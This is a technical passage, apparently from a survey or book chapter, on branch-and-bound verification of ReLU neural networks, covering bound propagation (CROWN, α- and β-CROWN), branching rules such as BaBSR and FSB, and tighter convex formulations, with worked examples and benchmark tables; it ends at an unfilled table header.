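All five bounds equal the optimal values of the five linear programs that the solver had to solve for this tree. They match because each unstable ReLU here has a negative weight, which leaves only one edge to use, and because in every row some minimizing input happens to satisfy the node's splits. They would not match on every network.

Duality links bound propagation to linear programming. The dual of a minimization problem is a maximization over multipliers, one for each constraint, and every permitted setting of the multipliers gives a valid lower bound. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) describes bound propagation as evaluating such a dual at a single point, usually not the best one. The calculation resembles the backward pass that computes gradients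 during training, so it can use the same software and hardware.

CROWN needs pre-activation bounds before it can draw its lines. It gets them by treating each hidden neuron in turn as the output and bounding it from below and above, so a network with thousands of neurons needs thousands of these calculations. As De Palma and colleagues point out, this step can easily take most of the time, which is why verifiers that solved linear programs for the final output still tended to use faster propagation for the hidden layers.

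### Many nodes in one batch

In the table above, multiplying the weights on a and b by the network's weight matrix gives the weights on x1 and x2, and the matrix is the same for every row. A GPU can therefore stack the rows and process all of the nodes in one matrix product. Each row keeps its own values of l and u and its own splits.

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a branch-and-bound verifier around bounds that a GPU can compute quickly. It takes n open nodes at a time, splits each on a ReLU and bounds all the resulting children in one batch. The search starts with only one open node, which would leave most of the GPU idle, but the verifier can fill the batch by splitting that node on several neurons at once.

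Verification is better suited than ordinary optimization to processing many nodes in parallel. An optimization solver that processes a thousand nodes at once may waste work on nodes it could have discarded after finding a better solution. A verifier cannot waste work this way when the property is true, so it may as well split all the open nodes at once.

Memory limits batch size. On a GPU with 24 GB, Wang and colleagues used batches of 4,096 for several small convolutional networks, 1,024 for Base, and 256 for CNN-B-Adv, on which the general solver had fallen furthest behind. They used batches of only 10 for a larger convolutional network and 8 for a residual network. Batches of thousands are thus possible only on fairly small networks, although computing each bound on a large network already involves a good deal of parallel arithmetic.

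### Lagrangian decomposition

The bounds from a single CROWN pass are often too loose to support a tree search. Bunel and colleagues' 2020 method instead solves the triangle relaxation on a GPU, to any accuracy the user chooses.

The method cuts the network into blocks. The first block contains the input box and the first linear layer, and each later block contains a ReLU layer and the linear layer after it. Neighbouring blocks share the values v that pass between them. The method gives each block its own copy of these values, v_A in the earlier block and v_B in the later one. It then replaces the requirement that the copies agree with a term ρ·(v_B − v_A) in the objective, where the multiplier ρ can take any value.

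With ρ fixed, the blocks are independent and easy to minimize. In the first block, the minimum sets each input to its lower or upper limit. In a ReLU block, the minimum for each unstable neuron lies at one of the triangle's three corners, so the method evaluates all three and keeps the lowest value. The sum of these minima is a valid lower bound for any ρ, because on a real input the two copies are equal and the extra term is zero.

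In the two-neuron network, setting ρ = 0 for both neurons gives a bound of −1.5, the interval result. With ρ = 1/2 for both, each neuron contributes the smallest value of v/2 − y over the corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2), which is −1. The first block contributes the smallest value of −(a + b)/2 = −x1, which is also −1. The bound is then 2.5 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, the linear program's optimum. The simpler version of the method finds such a ρ by repeatedly raising it wherever v_B exceeds v_A and lowering it wherever v_B is smaller.

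Bunel and colleagues bounded 200 to 300 nodes at once in this way. They started each node from its parent's multipliers, so their method kept the warm-start advantage that dual simplex has in a search tree. But the method converges slowly. Wang and colleagues write that it typically needs hundreds of iterations to approach the linear program's solution.

### Optimized slopes and the missing constraint

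*Fast and Complete* improved CROWN's bound by adjusting the slopes α. CROWN had set them with a quick heuristic, but any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the values that give the tightest bound. This version is called α-CROWN.

A network with one ReLU shows how much the slope can matter. The function f = ReLU(x) − x/2, where a shortcut connection supplies the second term, has a true minimum of 0 for x between −1 and 1. Since the ReLU has a positive weight, CROWN replaces it with the lower bound α·x and gets f ≥ (α − 1/2)·x, whose minimum over this interval is −|α − 1/2|. Both α = 0 and α = 1 give a bound of −0.5, while α = 1/2 gives the exact minimum, 0.

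The linear program also returns 0, because it uses both lower edges of the triangle together. Its dual has a multiplier μ for the edge y ≥ 0 and a multiplier γ for the edge y ≥ v. The parameter α corresponds to γ/(μ + γ), the share of the weight on the second edge, so choosing α is a way of choosing the linear program's multipliers.

Deep-learning software computes the gradient of the bound with respect to every slope, so a verifier can improve all the slopes together by gradient ascent. Xu and colleagues took 100 steps at the root and at most 10 at each later node, stopping as soon as a bound became positive. When they ran batches with the heuristic slopes instead, their verifier was slightly slower than the one based on linear programs, because the bounds were too loose for the faster computation at each node to compensate.

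After a split on a neuron, α-CROWN uses the correct line for that neuron but still minimizes over the whole input box, including the inputs that the split excludes. Xu and colleagues prove with a small example that this makes the search incomplete. Two ReLUs receive the same input x, between −1 and 1, and the task is to prove that f ≥ 0, where f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0.

Splitting both neurons gives four cases. When both are on or both are off, f = 0 and the proof succeeds. When the first is off and the second is on, the output becomes 0 − x, whose minimum over the box is −1, so the proof fails. The fourth case fails in the same way. No input can put two identical neurons in different states, but α-CROWN cannot detect this. The question is trivial, but the search ends without an answer because every ReLU is already fixed and there is nothing left to split.

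A linear program includes the splits as constraints and detects such contradictions. Xu and colleagues therefore called a solver, but only when the list of open nodes reached 12,000. If the solver proved a node or found it contradictory, the verifier also checked the parent, because settling the parent removes every node below it. Using the solver made the verifier complete, but the hardest cases still depended on linear programming.

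### Multipliers for the splits

β-CROWN brings the splits into the backward pass. Suppose that a node has the split v ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the product β·v is zero or negative on every input the split allows, so adding it to the objective cannot raise the objective on those inputs. The minimum of the new expression over the whole box is therefore still a valid lower bound for the node. For a split v ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts β·v instead. In the program, this means adding β to the neuron's weight, or subtracting it, as the pass goes backwards through the ReLU layer. The rest of CROWN stays the same.

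As an example, suppose that the backward pass leaves the expression −x1 − 0.5·x2 to minimize over the box with inputs between −1 and 1, and that the node has the split x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Ignoring the split gives −1.5, at the corner (1, 1), which the split excludes. With the multiplier, the expression becomes

−x1 − 0.5·x2 + β·(x1 + x2) = (β − 1)·x1 + (β − 0.5)·x2,

and its minimum over the box is

−|β − 1| − |β − 0.5|.

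At β = 0 this is −1.5 again. At β = 0.25 it is −1, and for every β from 0.5 to 1 it is −0.5, the maximum. The linear program with the split also has an optimal value of −0.5, at (1, −1). A poor choice such as β = 2 gives −2.5, a loose but still correct bound, so the verifier can stop searching for β at any time.

Multipliers also solve the example with two identical ReLUs. When the first is off and the second is on, the splits are x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, and the expression is −x. With multipliers β1 and β2, it becomes (β1 − β2 − 1)·x. Setting β1 = 1 and β2 = 0 gives a bound of 0, which proves f ≥ 0. If the splits leave no input, not even a boundary point, the multipliers can raise the bound without limit, and the verifier discards the node once the bound is positive.

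Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete without a linear-programming solver. Once the state of every unstable neuron is fixed, only the β values remain, and the bound is a concave function of them, so gradient ascent with a suitable step size reaches the optimum. They add that most real runs finish or time out long before every unstable neuron is fixed. Their program also stops if the list of open nodes outgrows the available memory.

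### When the bound equals the linear program

The agreement with the linear program in these examples follows from a general result. Wang and colleagues prove that if the pre-activation bounds l and u are fixed, the β-CROWN bound with the best α and β equals the optimum of the linear program with triangle relaxations and all the split constraints. The proof matches α and β to the multipliers in that program's dual, and a linear program with an optimum has the same optimal value as its dual.

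This answers part of the objection that bound propagation is only a weaker linear program. With the same l and u, its bound can never exceed the linear program's, and it will usually fall a little short if the verifier takes a limited number of gradient steps (20 in Wang and colleagues' experiments). This shortfall comes from stopping early, so the user can reduce it by taking more steps. A small shortfall often makes no difference, because the verifier needs only a positive bound at each node.

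The objection fails when l and u are free to change. A linear program has to treat them as constants, because otherwise the slanted edge u·(v − l)/(u − l) would make it nonlinear. Bound propagation computes l and u with backward passes that have their own slopes. Gradient ascent can adjust those slopes too, which shrinks the triangles while improving the final bound. The combined problem is not concave, so the ascent may miss the best slopes, but any slopes it reaches give a valid bound.

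Optimizing every slope separately would take too much computation, because each hidden neuron would need its own slopes for all the neurons before it. With L layers of d neurons, the number of variables grows as L²d². *Fast and Complete* used one set of slopes for all the bounds, which grows only as L·d. Wang and colleagues used one set for each layer, shared by all the neurons in that layer, so the number grows as L²d.

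Wang and colleagues also compared these bounds without branching on the seven SDP-FO networks, with 200 images per network. The table shows the percentage of images that each method proved robust.

| Network | CROWN | Linear program, l and u from CROWN | α-CROWN, l and u optimized | Linear program, same optimized l and u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
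| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 23.5 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 |

Optimized bound propagation proved more images than the linear program with ordinary CROWN bounds on three networks and the same number on the other four. When the linear program used the optimized l and u, the two methods tied on all seven, but the linear program took at least 14 times as long. The individual bounds may still have differed, though not by enough to change the number of images proved. In one case plotted by Xu and colleagues, a linear program with the optimized l and u gave a slightly tighter bound than the propagation that had produced them.

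Inside the search tree, the advantage over linear programming is smaller. Wang and colleagues found that recomputing all the pre-activation bounds at every node took too long on the networks they tested, so they computed them once at the root and then updated only those of the neurons they split. With the same l and u, a linear program at the same node would give a bound at least as tight. They accepted looser bounds so they could explore more nodes, and report that this worked better for most models.

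They made the opposite choice for four small fully connected digit classifiers, giving Gurobi up to 80 percent of the time budget to compute some pre-activation bounds with mixed-integer programs. They used β-CROWN only for the branching that followed. They considered this approach impractical for larger networks, though the tighter bounds were worth the time on networks of this size.

Fast GPU bounds also rely on the triangle relaxation. If the triangles are too loose, neither more gradient steps nor solving the linear program exactly with the same l and u will help. The verifier then has to keep splitting, and a faster GPU only reduces the total time by a constant factor.

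## The case for branching rules that use the network

The neuron a verifier splits on affects how many more splits the proof will need. Supporters of specialized branching argue that general-purpose solvers choose neurons poorly because they lack the relevant information. A MILP solver receives each unstable ReLU as a binary variable with a few coefficients. A specialized verifier can use the neuron's layer, its bounds l and u, and the weights between it and f to estimate, before splitting, how much a split would raise the bound.

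### What fractional values and pseudo-costs reveal

Suppose the relaxed solution puts a neuron on the slanted edge of its triangle. The big-M encoding then forces

z = (v − l)/(u − l),

which is just the position of v between its two bounds. A value near 0.5 means that v is near the middle of its range. The formula does not include the weight on the neuron's output, so a neuron that barely affects f can look as promising as one that dominates it.

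On the lower edges, where the relaxation is exact, z is not unique. If v is positive and y = v, for example, any z from v/u to 1 satisfies the constraints, so the solver may report a fractional z for a neuron whose output is already correct.

Fractional values still help the solver rule out some neurons. If a neuron's z equals 0 or 1, the relaxed solution already satisfies one of the two cases, so splitting on that neuron leaves at least one child with the parent's bound (unless the solver also tightens other bounds). On a large network, many candidates may still remain.

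Pseudo-costs measure the effect on f directly, but only after the solver has branched on a variable several times. When De Palma and colleagues ran Gurobi's MIP solver on a network with 16,643 ReLUs and a one-hour limit per property, it explored 103 nodes on average. A tree of that size contains about 51 splits, enough to give eight observations to only six variables. For the rest, reliability branching would have to use strong branching, which solves more of the linear programs that were already slow.

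### The BaBSR score

Bunel and colleagues' rule, BaBSR, scores every unstable neuron with a single backward pass. The pass resembles CROWN's, except that the lower line of an unstable neuron has the same slope as the upper one, r = u/(u − l). Write c for the weight on the neuron's output when the pass reaches it, and k for the neuron's bias, the constant in the weighted sum v. The neuron then adds a constant to the bound on f that depends on its state:

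- If the neuron is off, it adds 0.
- If it is on, it adds c·k.
- If it is undecided, it adds r·c·k − r·|l|·max(0, −c).

The score compares the undecided case with the other two:

score = | max(0, −c·k) + r·c·k − r·|l|·max(0, −c) |.

BaBSR splits on the neuron with the highest score. If that score is below a threshold, it uses a backup score, r·|l|·max(0, −c), which multiplies the largest gap between the slanted edge and the true ReLU by the weight on it.

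A variant of the two-neuron network shows the calculation. Let

f = 3.6 − ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2),

with both inputs between −1 and 1, and call the neurons P and Q in that order. The true minimum is 0.6, but CROWN's bound at the root is −0.4. For P, c = −1, k = 1, l = −1 and u = 3, so r = 0.75. While undecided, P adds −0.75 − 0.75 = −1.5. Turning it off would raise this to 0, a gain of 1.5, and turning it on would raise it to −1, a gain of 0.5. The score is |1 − 0.75 − 0.75| = 0.5. For Q, which has no bias and ranges from −2 to 2, the score is 1.

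BaBSR therefore splits on Q. Both children get positive bounds, 0.6 and 0.1, so the proof ends after three nodes, whereas starting with P would take five.

The score is only an estimate, because it ignores how a split changes the weights that reach earlier layers. Full backward passes for the children of P give gains of 2 and 0 instead of 1.5 and 0.5.

### Filtered smart branching

Strong branching avoids this error by computing the bounds of the actual children, but doing so for thousands of neurons at every node would take too long. Filtered smart branching (FSB), which De Palma and colleagues introduced, does it for a short list:

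1. One backward pass scores all the unstable neurons.
2. In each layer, FSB keeps the neuron with the highest main score and the one with the highest backup score.
3. It computes bounds for both children of each candidate, using the tighter of CROWN and a similar propagation method.
4. It splits on the candidate whose weaker child has the highest bound.

Base, the small photograph classifier, has 3,172 ReLUs in three layers. FSB considers at most six of them and computes at most 12 child bounds, while full strong branching could need 6,344.

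FSB also changes the main score by replacing its maximum with a minimum, min(0, −c·k). The table applies both versions to the example.

| Neuron | BaBSR score | Score with minimum | Backup score | Bounds of the two children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.6 and −0.4 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 and 0.1 |

The new main score puts P on the list, and the backup score adds Q. The branching rule then picks Q because its weaker child has a bound of 0.1, compared with −0.4 for P's weaker child.

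De Palma and colleagues say the change favours splits that help both children. In this example it does the opposite, because the sum inside the absolute value is negative and taking a minimum increases its magnitude. The score with the minimum ranks P first although one of P's children gains nothing, a mistake that step 4 corrects.

Apart from the shortlist, filtered smart branching (FSB) is strong branching from integer programming with a bound that is faster to compute. A MILP solver limits the simplex pivots per candidate, whereas FSB uses bound propagation. FSB uses the network's structure both to choose the shortlist and to bound the child subproblems quickly.

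### Branching rules compared under the same bounds

De Palma and colleagues tested four branching rules inside one verifier. They computed all node bounds with the same GPU method, based on their Lagrangian decomposition, and changed only how the verifier chose a neuron. The tests used 100 properties on each of three networks: Base, a wider version with 6,244 ReLUs, and a deeper one with 6,756. Each property had a one-hour limit, and a timeout counted as a full hour. The table gives the mean number of nodes and mean time.

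| Rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 146,700 (823 s) | 67,496 (524 s) | 15,443 (234 s) |
| BaBSR with minimum | 125,989 (704 s) | 38,477 (300 s) | 13,573 (256 s) |
| Learned rule | 92,904 (634 s) | 25,337 (275 s) | 3,959 (88 s) |
| FSB | 85,434 (546 s) | 20,324 (247 s) | 1,702 (32 s) |

FSB cut the number of nodes by a factor of 1.7 on Base, 3.3 on Wide and 9 on Deep, and cut the time by factors of 1.5, 2.1 and 7. It also did better than a graph neural network that Lu and Kumar designed to imitate strong branching, and FSB needs no training. Choosing which neuron to branch on took negligible time compared with bounding.

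On Deep, using the minimum alone reduced the number of nodes but made the verifier slower, because it tended to pick neurons in earlier layers. After such a split, the verifier had to recompute the bounds of more neurons in later layers.

The test set may exaggerate FSB's lead over BaBSR. Lu and Kumar chose the size of each perturbation so that the problem reached a certain difficulty for BaBSR, which leaves out problems that are easy for BaBSR but hard for another rule.

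A larger gap is that the test includes no generic rule, since all four rules use the network. The nearest comparison in the same paper is between Gurobi's complete MIP solver and a BaBSR verifier that used Gurobi only for the linear program at each node. Both ran Gurobi on six processor cores. The MIP solver explored more nodes on average, with 13,929 against 7,014 on Base, 4,171 against 2,737 on Wide, and 6,268 against 848 on Deep. The true difference on Base is probably larger, because a run that times out stops adding nodes, and the MIP solver timed out on 57 percent of the properties, compared with 25 percent for the BaBSR verifier.

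The result favours BaBSR, especially because the MIP solver had presolve and cuts to keep the tree small. But the BaBSR verifier recomputed the bounds of later neurons on a GPU after each split, which shrinks the tree under any branching rule, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the reduction came from the choice of neuron.

### Looking more than one split ahead

A split can also affect how useful the next one will be. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, simulate two levels of splits before choosing the first. They take this approach from solvers for MILP and Boolean satisfiability, and treat FSB as the special case with one level. They also draw on the finding from MILP research that slower branching rules help most near the root, so they use lookahead for the first five levels or rounds of branching and then return to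 a faster rule.

One branching rule simulates candidate splits before choosing among them, and it has been tested in two verifiers. In Marabou, an SMT-based verifier that runs on CPUs, a split scores well if it stabilizes many other neurons in both children. If it stabilizes m neurons in one child and n in the other, its score is m·n/(m + n + 1). A split that stabilizes nine and one scores about 0.8, and one that stabilizes five in each scores about 2.3. The verifier can also keep facts that the simulation proves. If a neuron is on in both children, it must be on in the parent too, so the verifier never has to split on it. In α,β-CROWN, the score instead measures how much the bounds improve, and the verifier tests 15 candidates chosen by BaBSR.

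The gains in α,β-CROWN were modest. The verifier solved 617 of 1,072 instances from six image classifiers with FSB and 619 with lookahead. On solved instances that needed branching, lookahead reduced the mean time by 8 to 22 percent, depending on the network. Using lookahead for one or ten rounds instead of five did not change the number solved.

In Marabou, the results varied more. On a benchmark of 235 properties about activation patterns, adding lookahead to BaBSR raised the number solved from 30 to 47. The 47 may depend on a lucky setting, because changing one parameter from 5 to 4 or 6 reduced it to 36. On fully connected digit classifiers, lookahead usually added a few solved instances and sometimes lost one or more.

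The extra computation for lookahead is wasted on easy problems. In one example from Davis and colleagues, Marabou took 0.22 seconds without lookahead and 2.48 seconds with it, nearly all of it spent on simulated splits. On a hard example, seven seconds of lookahead reduced the total time from 538 seconds to 66.

### Splitting the inputs

A verifier can also split the input box instead of a ReLU. This tightens the pre-activation bounds throughout the network, and the verifier can halve the same input repeatedly, whereas it can split each ReLU only once. In the original two-neuron network, with f = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), halving the range of x1 gives lower bounds on f of about 1.17 and −0.17 for the two halves. Halving the second box again gives 0.7 and 0.1, which completes the proof in five nodes, the same number as splitting neurons.

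Splitting the input range works well when a network has few inputs. The usual example is ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance with five inputs each. To choose which input to split, a verifier can use a rule called smart branching. For each input, the rule bounds both halves with a fast method, which takes ten bounds for ACAS Xu. It then picks the input whose weaker half has the highest bound.

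A 32 × 32 colour photograph gives a network 3,072 inputs. Halving each input's range once produces 32 boxes for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but 2^3072 for the photograph. Most pixels also have little effect on any one neuron, so splitting one pixel's range tightens the bounds only slightly. De Palma and colleagues report that input splitting had proved ineffective on large convolutional networks, which is why verifiers for image classifiers usually split neurons.

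A MILP solver branches only on integer variables, so with the standard encoding it never splits the network's inputs, which are continuous. Specialized verifiers can also split the inputs on problems like ACAS Xu, even though these networks are small enough to suit a general solver in other respects.

### Learning from closed nodes

Branch and bound normally keeps nothing from a node it has proved. NeuralSAT, a verifier by Duong and colleagues, adds clause learning, a technique from Boolean satisfiability solvers. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes this family of verifiers as running a symbolic branch and bound over the on and off states of ReLUs.

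The verifier represents each neuron's state as a true-or-false variable. When it rules out a branch of the search, it can record a clause that excludes a combination of states that cannot occur in any counterexample. Suppose a network contains two ReLUs that receive the same value. Once the search has proved that the first cannot be off while the second is strictly on, every other branch can skip that combination.

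A clause from a closed node saves work only if it leaves out splits that the proof didn't need, because the tree never returns to the exact case defined by all the splits above that node. The benefit therefore depends on whether the verifier can identify those unneeded splits. Closed nodes can also supply cuts for the relaxation.

There is little direct evidence for clause learning. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, ran NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN on 690 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 343 and α,β-CROWN 307. NeuralSAT solved 47 that α,β-CROWN missed, and α,β-CROWN solved 11 that NeuralSAT missed. But the two verifiers differ in many ways besides clause learning, and both ran on an eight-core CPU machine, although α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs.

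### The order of the nodes

The main subject of that paper is Oliva, a verifier that changes the order in which it visits nodes. It gives priority to nodes that seem likely to contain a counterexample, using the score

0.5 · depth/(number of neurons) + 0.5 · (node's bound)/(lowest bound).

A deep node has a tighter relaxation, so a negative bound there is stronger evidence of a real violation. But in practice the depth term is tiny. On a network with 3,172 ReLUs, it adds about 0.003 to the score of a node at depth 20, so the order in which nodes are explored depends almost entirely on the bound.

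The greedy version of Oliva solved 539 of the 690 problems, and a second version, which sometimes picks a less promising node at random, solved 510. A baseline that visited nodes in the order it created them solved 276. The greedy version's improvement over the baseline came from false properties. On true properties, where the order does not affect the size of the tree, the two took about the same time.

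Oliva's baseline was weak because it visited nodes in first-come-first-served order, which is a slow way to find a counterexample. The original BaBSR verifier already visited the node with the lowest bound first, and De Palma and colleagues fill each GPU batch by the same rule. Oliva's lead over its baseline is therefore evidence for an ordering that some verifiers already used.

E-Globe combines node order with the choice of neuron. It searches for a bad input with a nonlinear solver, records which neurons are on and off for that input, and adjusts the FSB scores to match that pattern. Li and colleagues aim to reach the worst case early, not to reduce the total number of branches. They report that lower bounds rise faster than with FSB alone.

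### Whether cheap bounds make good branching unnecessary

Bounding thousands of nodes at once on a GPU may not make up for a poor branching rule. In one experiment, De Palma and colleagues kept BaBSR's branching rule and changed only the method for bounding nodes. On Base, the search with exact linear programs averaged 7,014 nodes and timed out on 25 percent of the properties. With single-pass propagation on a GPU, it processed about 726,000 nodes, roughly 100 times as many, and still timed out on 66 percent. Optimized slopes and split multipliers would have tightened those bounds, but the result shows that a tree can grow faster than a GPU can process it.

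Their slower GPU method, which improves each bound over 100 iterations, did beat the linear programs. The time it saved can be compared with the time saved by better branching:

| Change | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs to GPU bounds, both with BaBSR | 1,352 to 809 s | 1,237 to 499 s | 783 to 207 s |
| BaBSR to FSB, both with GPU bounds | 823 to 546 s | 524 to 247 s | 234 to 32 s |

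On Deep, the better branching rule reduced running time by a larger factor than the move to GPU bounds did, and on the other two networks the two factors were similar. Counting each timeout as one hour probably understates both improvements. The small gains from lookahead in α,β-CROWN suggest that returns diminish after FSB, at least on the networks Davis and colleagues tested.

Good branching can make little difference when bounds are slow to compute. On the network with 16,643 ReLUs, the BaBSR verifier with linear programs explored 32 nodes per property on average, against 103 for Gurobi's MIP solver. Yet both timed out on 25.6 percent of the properties, and their mean times were almost the same, at 1,314 and 1,353 seconds. The BaBSR verifier took about 40 seconds per node, so it could not explore enough of the tree to benefit from choosing its splits well.

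## The case for stronger formulations of the ReLU

Computing bounds faster and branching better both leave the triangle relaxation unchanged. Some researchers in integer programming, including Ross Anderson, Joey Huchette, Christian Tjandraatmadja and Juan Pablo Vielma, see the triangle as the weak point. When the triangles are too loose, the search must split many neurons, and on a hard instance the search tree can become too large for any hardware. These researchers replace the triangle with a tighter description of each ReLU, which raises the bound before the first split.

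### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much tightness verifiers lose by using the triangle relaxation. They first showed that CROWN and most other fast verifiers of the time approximate the same kind of convex program, which relaxes each activation function separately. For ReLU networks, the tightest program of this kind is the linear program with triangles, so none of these verifiers can give a tighter bound than its exact optimum. This limit is called the convex relaxation barrier. Switching to the dual doesn't avoid it, because the dual of the unrelaxed problem has the same optimal value as the linear program.

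Salman and colleagues then tested whether reaching the limit would be good enough. They solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for l and one for u, and used these bounds in the programs for later layers and finally for the outputs. Their experiments took more than 22 years of CPU time on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The third column gives the percentage of test images for which an attack found an adversarial example. The last three columns give upper bounds on the true percentage, computed by MIPVerify with one hour per image, by the exact linear programs, and by a single-pass method similar to CROWN.

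| Training | ε | Attack | MIPVerify | Exact linear programs | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.4 | 48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9 | 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| With the relaxation in the training loss | 0.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |

In the first two rows, solving the linear programs exactly closed only a small part of the gap between the single-pass method and the attack. Some of the gap may be adversarial examples the attack missed. But in the third row, MIPVerify settled every image, and the attack had missed only about 1 percent of them.

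MIPVerify's figures also support the case for tighter relaxations. In the second row, MIPVerify left about 18 percent of the images undecided after an hour each, on a network with only 200 ReLUs. Branch and bound can overcome the barrier because every split removes a triangle, but a loose initial relaxation makes the search long even on a network this small.

Optimizing the slopes, as α-CROWN does, cannot get past the barrier without branching. Solving the linear programs exactly already gives each neuron the tightest l and u that the triangle relaxation allows, so α-CROWN can at best match those bounds.

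The third row suggests that taking the relaxation into account during training can reduce the need for a stronger formulation. The triangles then fit the trained network fairly well, so a stronger formulation would help little. This is only an option for someone who can choose how to train the network.

### An exact description of one ReLU

The triangle relaxation loses information because it uses only v, the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, and not the individual inputs. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, show how large the loss can be. If a neuron adds up 784 pixels, each between −0.1 and 0.1, and half are at 0.1 and half at −0.1, then v and the true output are both 0. But v can range from −78.4 to 78.4, so the triangle allows any output up to 39.2. Since every pixel is at one of its limits, the point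 is a corner of the input box, where the tightest convex relaxation allows only the true output.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, give the complete list of inequalities for this tightest relaxation. The list is easier to read after a change of notation. For each input x_i of the neuron, let

- t_i be the input's position in its range, from 0 at the limit where it makes v smallest to 1 at the limit where it makes v largest
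- c_i be the amount by which v rises when t_i goes from 0 to 1, which is |w_i| times the width of the range

Then v = l + c_1·t_1 + … + c_n·t_n, where l and u are the interval bounds on v. Each upper inequality in the list has the form

y ≤ g_1·t_1 + … + g_n·t_n,

where the weights g_i add up to u and each g_i lies between 0 and c_i.

Such an inequality holds for every real input. When the neuron is off, y = 0, and the right-hand side is at least y because it is never negative. When the neuron is on, y = v, and the right-hand side minus v equals −l minus the sum of (c_i − g_i)·t_i. That sum is largest when every t_i is 1, where it equals (u − l) − u = −l, so the difference is never negative.

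The triangle's upper edge also belongs to this family. It spreads the total weight u over the inputs in proportion to c_i. The strongest inequalities instead assign some inputs their full c_i, one more input whatever is left, and the rest nothing. Together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and the limits on the inputs, these inequalities describe the smallest convex region that contains the neuron's true behaviour over the box.

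The number of inequalities can be huge because there are many ways to choose which inputs receive the weight. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that a neuron with d inputs can need up to ⌈d/2⌉ times (d choose ⌈d/2⌉) inequalities, which is 2 for two inputs and about 1.8 million for twenty.

Given a relaxed solution, a solver needs only the inequality in the list that this solution violates most, which is the one with the smallest right-hand side. To find it, the solver sorts the inputs by t_i and assigns weight to the smallest first, up to c_i each, until it has used up the total u. If the relaxed y is above the result, the solver has found a cut; otherwise, no inequality in the list excludes the point. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a version that avoids the sorting and runs in time linear in the number of inputs.

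In the 784-pixel example, this procedure puts all the weight on the 392 pixels with t_i = 0, and the limit on y falls from 39.2 to 0.

### The two-neuron network without a tree

The two-neuron network f = 2.5 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), with a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, needed three leaves and five linear programs under the triangle relaxation. Its relaxed minimum was −0.5, reached, for example, at (1, 0), where each relaxed ReLU outputs 1.5.

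For a, both inputs have c = 2, and the total weight is u = 2. At the point (1, 0), the positions are t_1 = 1 and t_2 = 0.5, so all the weight goes on x2. This gives

ReLU(a) ≤ 2·t_2 = x2 + 1.

For b, the weight on x2 is negative, so t_2 = (1 − x2)/2, and the same step gives

ReLU(b) ≤ 1 − x2.

At (1, 0) both inequalities limit the output to 1, so both exclude the relaxed value of 1.5. Adding them cancels x2:

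ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≤ 2, and therefore f ≥ 0.5.

This is the true minimum. The solver proves the property at the root with one more linear program, without branching. The triangle's edge for a was (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, the average of x1 + 1 and x2 + 1. The proof needed one of these two inequalities on its own, but the triangle contained only their average.

The example is unusually favourable. Combining exact descriptions of each neuron does not usually give an exact description of the whole network. In deeper layers, the box consists of bounds on the previous layer's outputs, and if these are loose, the inequalities are too.

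### What the inequalities cost a general solver

Anderson and colleagues had derived a version of these inequalities for MILPs, with the binary variable z. Write p_i and q_i for the limits of x_i that make v smallest and largest, and k for the neuron's bias. Every set I of inputs gives one inequality:

y ≤ Σ_{i in I} w_i·(x_i − p_i·(1 − z)) + (k + Σ_{i not in I} w_i·q_i)·z.

The empty set gives y ≤ u·z, and the set of all inputs gives y ≤ v − l·(1 − z). These are the two upper inequalities of the big-M encoding, so big-M uses two of the family's 2^n inequalities. With the whole family, z is 0 or 1 at every corner of a single neuron's relaxation, and a formulation with this property is called ideal.

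Giving each neuron its own copy of its input variables also yields a compact ideal formulation, but it makes the program much larger. A layer of 100 neurons that follows another layer of 100 then needs 10,100 continuous variables instead of 100. Anderson and colleagues found this burdensome in practice, so they start from the big-M encoding and add violated inequalities as needed. They report that a few rounds of these cuts reduced Gurobi's solve time on digit classifiers by orders of magnitude.

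Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested the new inequalities on larger networks, without branching. For each network, they used the first 1,000 test images, excluding those it misclassified. The table gives the number of images each method verified and its average time per image. "Propagation" is DeepPoly, a method very similar to CROWN, and "exact" means the method uses the new inequalities. The last column gives the number of images on which an attack failed.

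| Network | Propagation | Propagation, exact | Linear program | Linear program, exact | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
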